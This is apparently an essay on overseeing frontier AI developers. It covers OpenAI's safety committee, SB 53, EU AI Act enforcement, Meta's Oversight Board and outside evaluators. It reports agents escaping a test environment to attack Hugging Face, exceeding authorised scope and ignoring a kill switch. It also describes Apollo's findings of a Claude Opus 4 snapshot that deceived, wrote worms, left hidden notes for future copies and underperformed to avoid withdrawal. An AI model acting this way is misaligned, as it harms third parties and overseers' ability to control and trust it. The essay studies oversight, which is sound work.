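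This rule is easier to satisfy than it looks. A director may sincerely believe that sales serve the mission because OpenAI needs revenue to build safe AI before a careless rival builds something worse. The rule also depends on directors recognising that a question is one of safety. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain welcomed the fact that the term covers everything the committee's members decide in that role, but OpenAI has not publicly described what else it covers. Management could treat a decision that never reaches the committee as ordinary business.

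OpenAI's nonprofit must give Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that ends the nonprofit's sole right to appoint the company's directors, or otherwise materially weakens its special shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The nonprofit must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, though the notice period isn't fixed. Jennings gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Senior people from OpenAI must be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and the company must provide timely information about its operations for those meetings.

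These duties mostly concern OpenAI's structure. The memorandum does not specifically require OpenAI to tell the state that a model has escaped from a test, that management has rejected its safety advisers' recommendation or that the committee has stopped a release. Bonta can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review a change of control, but not to investigate a safety incident. In an interview for Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025), Jennings said she expected the safety expert on the nonprofit's board to report any issues immediately, though the California agreement does not require this.

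### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research, and sets thresholds, the highest of which is called Critical. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. The safety committee oversees the decision and can reverse it.

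Suppose a new model is good enough at finding software flaws to cross a threshold, and the advisory group recommends holding it for a month while engineers improve its filters. Altman could follow the advice or approve the release anyway. If he approved it, the committee could overrule him and require the delay. It could also require a delay if Altman and the advisory group both favoured release, because the memorandum lets it be more cautious than the thresholds require.

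This sequence has no separate step for government demands. A demand would normally reach leadership first, as the White House's request over GPT-5.6 did, and the committee's role depends on what officials want. If they want a delay, leadership can agree to it without the committee, and the committee can impose one if leadership refuses. If they want a safeguard removed, leadership might agree against the advisory group's recommendation, but the committee should be able to refuse under its approval right. The memorandum gives the committee no particular role in answering a demand for records. None of these groups can set aside a binding order.

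In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to reveal whether the committee had reviewed the Pentagon agreement, in which OpenAI accepted all lawful uses. If the committee did not review it, the approval right is narrower in practice than the words "safety and security" suggest.

The framework also needs updating. OpenAI last revised it in April 2025, before the restructuring, so it doesn't mention the committee's power to stop a deployment that the thresholds permit. OpenAI had intended to write safeguards for the Critical level before any model reached it. On 1 September 2026, two weeks after promising an update, it placed its Astra model at that level in cybersecurity without having written them. Whether or not this broke the framework, it made oversight harder, because neither the advisory group nor a committee that might have wanted to reverse leadership's decision had a published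 standard for judging Astra's safeguards.

### What the committee did in 2026

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," he told the court. He added that the committee's requests for more data had delayed models many other times, and that nobody had pushed back.

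This partly answers Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, or why. Management also accepted both requests, so they don't show what would happen if management resisted.

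#### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, escaped their test environment. About 700 of them took part in a two-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. A check before release could not have prevented this, because OpenAI wasn't releasing anything. But the committee's authority also covers safety practices during development, so it could probably have had the tests stopped if it had known about the warning signs.

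According to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests with a patch. The campaign could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about these earlier problems. After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation.

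#### The pauses and the shelved model

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) links the decision to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level.

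OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted in Arab News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* instead attributes the pause to an agent that got past several safeguards and did not respond to a kill switch.

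Three days later OpenAI said it was delaying its latest model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, and that it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the delay "a good decision" in an interview for WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026).

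The public record does not show whether the committee ordered, approved or knew in advance about any of these three decisions. Altman himself said the August pause followed from OpenAI's commitment to intervene when its models' abilities outpaced its safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's own August posts, identified no role for the committee in that pause. News reports attribute the September decisions to the company. The committee may still have approved all three, since companies usually announce such decisions in their own name.

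Who approved the August restart is a better test of the committee's authority than who ordered the pause, because leadership needs no permission to be more careful. Resuming the largest training run six weeks after the attack, with Astra possibly at the Critical level, meant accepting more risk. If the committee's approval right covers development as well as release, it should have had to agree. The same question arises over ending the September pause, because OpenAI's promise to wait until "we are confident" does not specify who must be confident.

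OpenAI has been clearer about small emergencies. Under the monitoring rules it described in August, safety, security and research teams get an alert when a model appears to have crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The committee could not meet that fast, so it makes sense for employees to have this authority, provided someone tells the committee when they use it.

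### How the attorneys general responded

In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware has served one too. Fifteen other attorneys general wrote to demand that OpenAI preserve its records and stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show the testing was safe. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* mentions no order backing the letter, so the call to stop testing was a request, though the officials who made it can sue.

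On 16 November Bonta sued both OpenAI and the foundation that is supposed to oversee it. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered Bonta's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major lab has found, and that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

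Bonta's two claims rest on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on the 2025 memorandum. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he wants court-ordered changes, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. A claim under the memorandum would probably be harder to prove. He would have to show either that directors had considered money when making a safety decision, and they are unlikely to have recorded doing so, or that OpenAI had withheld powers it promised to the committee. Still, he alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, which is roughly what the mission-only rule was meant to prevent.

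Bonta's announcements concern the hacking incidents and his investigation. They don't mention any discussion with the committee, or any request that OpenAI pause training or shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have raised those decisions at its regular meetings with the attorneys general, but the content of those meetings isn't public.

### Shared directors and inside knowledge

In September 2026, nine of the foundation's ten directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the company's board. The other members of his committee were therefore overseeing a company they also helped to direct. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and the two directors who joined in July run Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety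 team at OpenAI, has argued that the committee needs more independence to work well.

Sharing directors is reasonable because a release is hard to judge from outside. A director who attends the company's meetings may learn which tests the staff rushed and which engineers are worried. Outsiders who saw only management's summary might approve whatever they received. Shared directors also have less of a conflict on paper than it might seem, because the mission-only rule also applies to safety decisions on the company's board.

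But Kolter's position weakens this argument. He gets the company's board papers and attends its board meetings without being a director. If that access is enough for the committee's chair to judge a release, it should be enough for the other members, and OpenAI could give it to them without giving them board seats.

Neither arrangement helps with information that never reaches the board. Employees noticed the suspicious agents in June, but the committee is made up of part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Under the memorandum, the company must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. So the committee could have its own engineers if that board insisted. Taylor may not see the need,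 since he testified in Musk's case that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

The attorneys general gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to add a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had not named one by September. The memorandum doesn't require the new director to join the safety committee, so OpenAI could comply and still leave Kolter as the committee's only member without a seat on the company's board. Putting the new director on the committee and giving it a few engineers who report only to it would make it more independent than the requirement alone would.

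## California and European rules on developers' own commitments

The two attorneys general could set terms for OpenAI because it wanted to restructure without a lawsuit. Few developers are in that position, but two laws now apply to the safety commitments of most large ones. Since January 2026, California has required these developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that fail to meet the safety duties in the EU's AI Act.

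### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

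Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities, the safeguards that follow from them, the security of model weights and the internal governance to ensure staff carry out the framework. The developer sets the thresholds and safeguards itself, so it decides how much danger is acceptable, and California requires it to follow what it has decided.

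The law also sets several deadlines:

- The developer must review its framework at least once a year.
- Within 30 days of a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification.
- By the time it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, the part played by outside evaluators and the other steps it took under the framework.
- Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, it must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

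A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. Only the attorney general can sue. The penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, which is trivial for the largest developers.

SB 53's effect on directors may matter more than its fines. Directors' duty under Delaware law to monitor legal compliance does little to enforce voluntary promises, but SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to violate its own safety framework. Directors who knowingly approved a release that violated the framework would be in much the same legal position as directors who knowingly broke a mine safety rule.

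A developer may be able to avoid breaching its framework by amending it first. Read literally, the 30-day deadline would let a board weaken a safeguard on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later. The text does not settle whether this is allowed, and a court might hold that the company must comply with the version it has published, so the old safeguard still applied on Tuesday.

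SB 53 also makes it harder for directors to remain ignorant of safety problems. A large developer must give its safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers and violations. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. The Delaware judges in the Blue Bell ice cream case faulted a board for lacking this kind of reporting. A quarterly summary would still arrive too late for an emergency like the attack on Hugging Face.

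### Conflicts with federal contracts

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

The exemption's reach depends largely on the word "strictly". A contract that permits all lawful uses, like the one OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, does not by itself stop a developer from testing its models or securing their weights, so the company can honour both the contract and its safety framework. If a framework promised a certain monitoring system for every model and an agency's contract required a version without it, California's law would stop applying, but only to the monitoring of that version. Since the developer chose to sign, the exemption in effect lets a company contract out of part of its state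 duty. A request made without a contract, such as the White House's over GPT-5.6, would not trigger the exemption.

SB 53 would probably not have helped Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. The law's duty to comply covers only a developer's framework on catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's two exclusions were in a usage policy. Developers must disclose their general restrictions on use when they release a model, but the law doesn't oblige them to keep those restrictions.

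### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early test of the law came in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical in its Preparedness Framework. In the model's safety report, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level.

To limit misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials, and used classifiers to send high-risk traffic to an older model, as OpenAI describes in *Cyber Safety*. The dispute was about the risk that the model itself might deceive its developers, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the High rating also required safeguards against this risk and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

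*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report it published with the model. It also said that its tests and internal Safety Advisory Group had found no long-range autonomy, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

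Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that the company should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

OpenAI may have been right about the model, but it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. Although it was unsure about both capabilities, it assumed that the model had reached High in cybersecurity but fell short on autonomy, and the second assumption spared it the extra safeguards. The complaint about timing is also fair, because a promise gives outsiders little assurance if the company explains what it meant only when it has to apply it.

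The ambiguity might not have been a complete defence in court. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but has no such excuse for failing to follow the framework. A judge who thought the framework plainly required the safeguards could therefore find a violation even if OpenAI had sincerely read it differently, though sincerity might reduce the penalty.

No judge appears to have considered it. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding or penalty seems to have followed. Rob Bonta's later lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the Hugging Face attack.

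A similar argument began in July over the models behind that attack. Fortune (2026) quoted Calvin as saying that one of them looked "awfully like" it had met the framework's criteria for Critical, a level that calls for safeguards before development continues. As in February, outsiders were using OpenAI's own framework to criticize it, and OpenAI was the first to interpret what the framework meant.

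### Whether enforcement makes promises vaguer

SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one. It is easy to tell whether a company has kept a promise of thirty days of testing by two outside laboratories before every release, but almost impossible if it promised outside testing only "where appropriate". A lawyer who cared only about avoiding penalties would therefore recommend the vaguer wording.

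Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed, so long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. Johnston was criticizing OpenAI, but his point also shows how easily a developer can comply by promising less. That same month, Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and turned several duties into public goals, though it gave other reasons for the change.

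The opposing argument is that disclosure makes weak promises visible. A developer has to cover all ten topics, so customers, journalists and prospective employees can compare an empty passage on outside testing with a rival's detailed one. The developer must also justify each material change and summarise what it did for each release. The GPT-5.3-Codex episode gives this argument some support, since a small watchdog group spotted a possible breach within days by comparing two published documents.

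Publicity probably works better against changes to a promise than against wording that was vague from the start. When a company weakens a promise, readers can compare the two versions and criticise the justification. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of violating its framework only because the framework was specific enough to argue about. If it had required safeguards against a rogue model "where warranted", critics could have complained that the wording was weak, but they could hardly have alleged a violation. Someone with power over the developer has to be able to reject a promise as inadequate to stop the drift towards vagueness, and SB 53 does not give the attorney general that power.

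### The European code and the companies that refused it

The EU's AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. According to EUbusiness, these duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

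Duties this broad leave a developer unsure how much testing is enough. To help, the EU published a code of practice in July 2025, drafted by independent experts after wide consultation. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most advanced models. Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework that defines which risks it considers acceptable, and reports on its models to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) stresses that the code is a voluntary way to prove compliance and exempts nobody from the law.

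Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta did not sign, and on 18 July 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. Later that month Elon Musk's xAI said it would sign only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach.

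Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty is hard to accept, since a company that signs the code has a clearer idea of what the Commission expects than one that doesn't. His complaint that the code goes beyond the Act is stronger. If he is right, a developer that signs takes on commitments the Act doesn't require, and critics will hold it to them.

A developer that refuses to sign the code still has the same legal duties. Under Article 55, as published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, a developer of an advanced model must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" if it follows neither the code nor a recognised European standard. Meta therefore has to show how its own methods meet each safety duty. For example, it could have an internal team test a model where a signatory would use outsiders, but it would have to persuade the Commission that the team finds dangers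 about as reliably. xAI has to make this sort of case only for transparency and copyright.

In practice the code may set the standard for all developers, including those that don't sign it. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects developers either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". He is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, so he has seen how the office behaves. If he is right, a company that doesn't sign would still have to do most of what the code requires, which partly supports Kaplan's worry. Signing also brings a small advantage, because the Commission must take a signatory's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

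### From a question to a fine

The Act lays out a series of steps, though the Commission does not have to use all of them.

1. **Information request.** The Commission can ask for the documents a developer has to keep and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires it to state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline.
2. **Structured dialogue.** The AI Office may hold formal talks with the developer. These are optional and can come before a request for information, for access to a model or for corrective measures.
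3. **Evaluation.** If the information is insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or have independent experts do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to demand access, including to source code.
4. **Commitments or measures.** During the dialogue a developer can offer to reduce a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission make that offer binding and declare the matter closed. Otherwise the Commission can require the company to correct a breach, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
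5. **Fine.** The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Act calls several of these steps requests, but they are in effect binding because a developer that ignores one can be fined. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

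The binding commitments resemble the promises Anthropic made to get Claude Fable 5 back online, but the grounds for reopening the matter are clearer. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) give examples of when the Commission may reopen a closed case: the developer breaks its commitments, the commitments prove ineffective, the decision rested on false information, or the model's risks change significantly. A board that approves such a commitment therefore has a fair idea of what could lead the Commission to reopen the case.

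#### The right to be heard

A developer has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages, and can ask to see the evidence in the Commission's file. For measures short of a fine, model developers have the procedural rights in an older EU regulation on product safety, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* sets out. That regulation normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts, except in urgent cases.

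The rules for urgent cases are the most contested. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine, if it sees an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. The trade association CCIA Europe objected to a draft of these rules in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026). It argued that the Act grants this power only over AI systems (finished products), not the models inside them, and that the draft gave developers no right to be heard. It also warned that such an order could disrupt the many products built on a model.

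The Commission kept the power in the final text. CCIA's argument about scope is serious, because procedural rules can't create powers that the Act does not contain. The Commission can reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model. An interim order would be the nearest European equivalent to Lutnick's order against Fable 5, but the Commission would have to identify an apparent infringement, which would give the company's lawyers a specific allegation to contest.

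### What the Commission has done so far

Before the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, its AI Office described informal compliance talks as "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, reserving its formal powers for cases where talks aren't sufficient. It also opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on others' models, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

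The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety, but did not name them. The questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside and how they monitor a model after release. She said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close talks with them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Many of them had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries.

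It is less clear how binding these first requests were. The Act obliges a developer to answer and allows a fine if it doesn't. But the office headed them "Simple request for information", and Euractiv reports that the Commission would follow an unanswered request with another before it could impose a fine. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* calls requests to model developers legally binding, though it notes that companies need not answer the simple requests the office can send about AI systems. A developer that objects to a question therefore seems to have some time to argue about it, though it can also be fined for a misleading answer.

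In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building secure facilities to test models itself and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. In October it was still reviewing the replies to its requests, according to Arab48. By early December it had apparently not announced a formal evaluation, a binding commitment, a corrective measure or a fine. Four months is a short time for a regulator, so the lack of such announcements is weak evidence of how strict it will be.

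### What is left to the board

A developer has promised thirty days of outside testing before each release, and a rival is about to launch a better product. Management asks the directors to cut the testing to ten days.

In California, the board can shorten the promised period to ten days by amending the framework, publishing the change and giving a reason, which could simply be that ten days are enough. Attorney General Rob Bonta could sue if the company released the model in breach of the old promise or lied about what it had done. He could not sue on the ground that ten days was too few, because the board decides what the company promises.

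In Europe the directors can shorten the testing too, but the company still has to evaluate the model properly and reduce its risks. The AI Office can ask why ten days are sufficient, test the model itself if the answer is unconvincing, and in a serious case keep it off the market. The board can choose how to comply only as long as it can persuade the Commission that its methods work. Once the Commission orders a measure, the directors can comply, challenge it in the EU courts or stop offering the model in Europe. A court challenge does not automatically suspend the order, so the company would have to obey it in the meantime or risk a fine.

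Neither law expressly requires the directors to make these decisions themselves. SB 53 requires the developer to describe its internal governance but lets it choose the arrangements. Under the AI Act, anyone authorised to represent the company, or its lawyers, can answer a request, but the company remains responsible for errors. An executive could therefore weaken a framework or offer the Commission a binding commitment before the board had discussed it. Directors who want a say should require management to bring both kinds of decision to them first.

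Directors should also check whether the two laws could conflict. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand access to the weights and require the developer to switch off any logging of what the Commission's testers do. But the developer may have promised in its framework to log every access to its weights, a sensible protection against theft. Obeying the Commission would then break the framework, which violates SB 53. The California law makes exceptions for federal law and federal contracts, but not for orders from foreign regulators. Bonta would be unlikely to sue over this, but directors shouldn't have to choose which law to break. They can avoid the problem by writing an exception for regulators' lawful access into the framework before the Commission asks.

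## Advice that a company is free to reject

The European Commission can fine a developer that ignores its measures, but a company can lawfully ignore people it has asked for advice. Some companies promise to answer their advisers anyway. Under a comply-or-explain rule, like the one Meta has worked under since 2021, a company either follows a recommendation or publishes its reasons for rejecting it. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic and OpenAI have made no similar promise to their outside evaluators, but both let the evaluators publish at least some findings. OpenAI also has a council on well-being, whose best-known advice became public through the press.

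### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. The panel is separate from Meta's board of directors, and it has much more power over individual posts than over policy.

When the Oversight Board rules on whether a post should stay up, Meta treats the ruling as binding because it promised to, not because a law requires it. In Facebook's *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions* (2021), the company said it would also apply rulings to new posts with the same content. Meta promised only to consider the board's policy recommendations and respond to them publicly, originally within 30 days.

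In *Facebook's Response to the Oversight Board's First Set of Recommendations*, Clegg (2021) reported that Facebook (now Meta) had carried out the board's first rulings immediately. The recommendations published with those rulings covered 17 areas, and the company committed to act on 11.

Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* sorts the company's answers into categories:

- **Implementing fully.** Meta agrees and has made the change or will make it.
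- **Implementing in part.** Meta agrees with the overall aim and will do related work.
- **Assessing feasibility.** Meta will decide later.
- **Work Meta already does.** Meta thinks it has already dealt with the matter.
- **No further action.** Meta won't make the change, because it disagrees or thinks the change isn't feasible.

The second category is the hardest to check, since Meta can endorse an aim and then choose how much to do about it.

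#### The cross-check opinion

Meta's cross-check system gave posts by certain prominent users an extra review before Meta removed them. Meta built it to avoid wrongly taking down posts, according to the company's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021). After the Wall Street Journal published disclosures about the system, Meta asked the Oversight Board for a review. The Board accepted the request in October 2021 and issued its opinion on 6 December 2022. It found, among other things, that the backlog of posts awaiting review could keep harmful ones online for too long.

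Meta agreed to reduce the backlog and to act immediately on posts that looked like severe violations. It said it was assessing whether it could let users opt out of cross-check. It refused five recommendations, according to The Verge Today's *Facebook meta cross check program oversight board response*. One would have publicly marked some of the accounts that benefited. Another would have warned people who reported such an account that Meta might take longer to act.

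Meta was willing to change how it ran cross-check, but not to show ordinary users which accounts received special treatment. Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program* connects this reluctance to the Oversight Board's earlier complaint that the company had not been "fully forthcoming" about the program. Meta had to answer the board's recommendations publicly, but this did not change its refusals.

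By mid-2025 the Oversight Board had made more than 300 recommendations. According to Meta's progress reports, the staff who ran cross-check asked the Board in March of that year how they might extend the system to more users, which suggests they saw some value in its advice. But Meta writes these reports itself, and outsiders have found some of its responses to the Board evasive. After the Board issued a separate opinion on how Meta treats the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", the digital rights group SMEX criticised the company's response as vague and not transparent about how it would carry out the recommendations.

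#### The changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would loosen its rules on hate speech. The Oversight Board later called the changes "hastily announced" and objected to the word "transgenderism" in the new text. In its formal answer, Meta declined to commit to any substantive change, according to Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'*. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so nobody inside the company was likely to overrule him because of the Oversight Board's criticism.

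Meta also began replacing fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, which users write. Before Meta extended the system to other countries, the Oversight Board published criteria for protecting human rights there. The board did not tell Meta to halt the expansion, according to Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*. This advice at least came early enough for Meta to follow it without publicly reversing a decision.

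### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to examine an early snapshot (a copy saved during training) of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described the results in the system card, the technical report it published with the model.

Apollo put the snapshot in artificial situations where deception would help it reach a goal, mostly after instructing it to pursue that goal "at any cost". The snapshot deceived more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. It tried to write self-spreading worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. It could also perform badly on purpose if it learned that a good result would lead to its withdrawal.

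Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Apollo still advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot "either internally or externally" because it schemed so often.

Anthropic largely agreed with the findings, which matched what its own staff had seen. It attributed most of the behaviour to the snapshot's tendency to follow harmful instructions and said it had largely fixed this, partly by restoring a training dataset it had accidentally left out. It pointed out that Apollo's scenarios were artificial, with company names like "SocialMedia Co." But it called the increase in deception since its previous model highly concerning. It released the finished Opus 4 on 22 May with ASL-3 safeguards.

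Apollo had advised against deploying a version that Anthropic then changed, so Anthropic didn't exactly reject the advice. But it had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model. It relied on its own similar scenarios to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* praised the system card overall but found it strange that Anthropic had not brought Apollo back for the final tests. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that its outside testers had received both early versions and final candidates of its o3 model, so Anthropic could have done this, at least in principle.

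It is unclear whether Anthropic's directors saw Apollo's advice. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safeguards the model needed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust received a report on the model's capabilities, with test scores on dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. Apollo's warning was mainly about the snapshot's tendency to deceive, so the report may not have included it.

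Evaluators can also refuse to give an opinion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* says that Apollo declined to provide a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Anthropic did not need Apollo's approval to release the model. A company that did would have had to wait or find another evaluator.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and that the evaluators would have "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

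An evaluator who tests only a finished model, as Apollo usually did, learns how it behaves in those tests. Researchers told NPR that such results often fail to predict how a model behaves elsewhere (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). An evaluator inside the company could also examine how staff trained the model and ask what worried them.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. The two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses, a standard Accenture does not meet.

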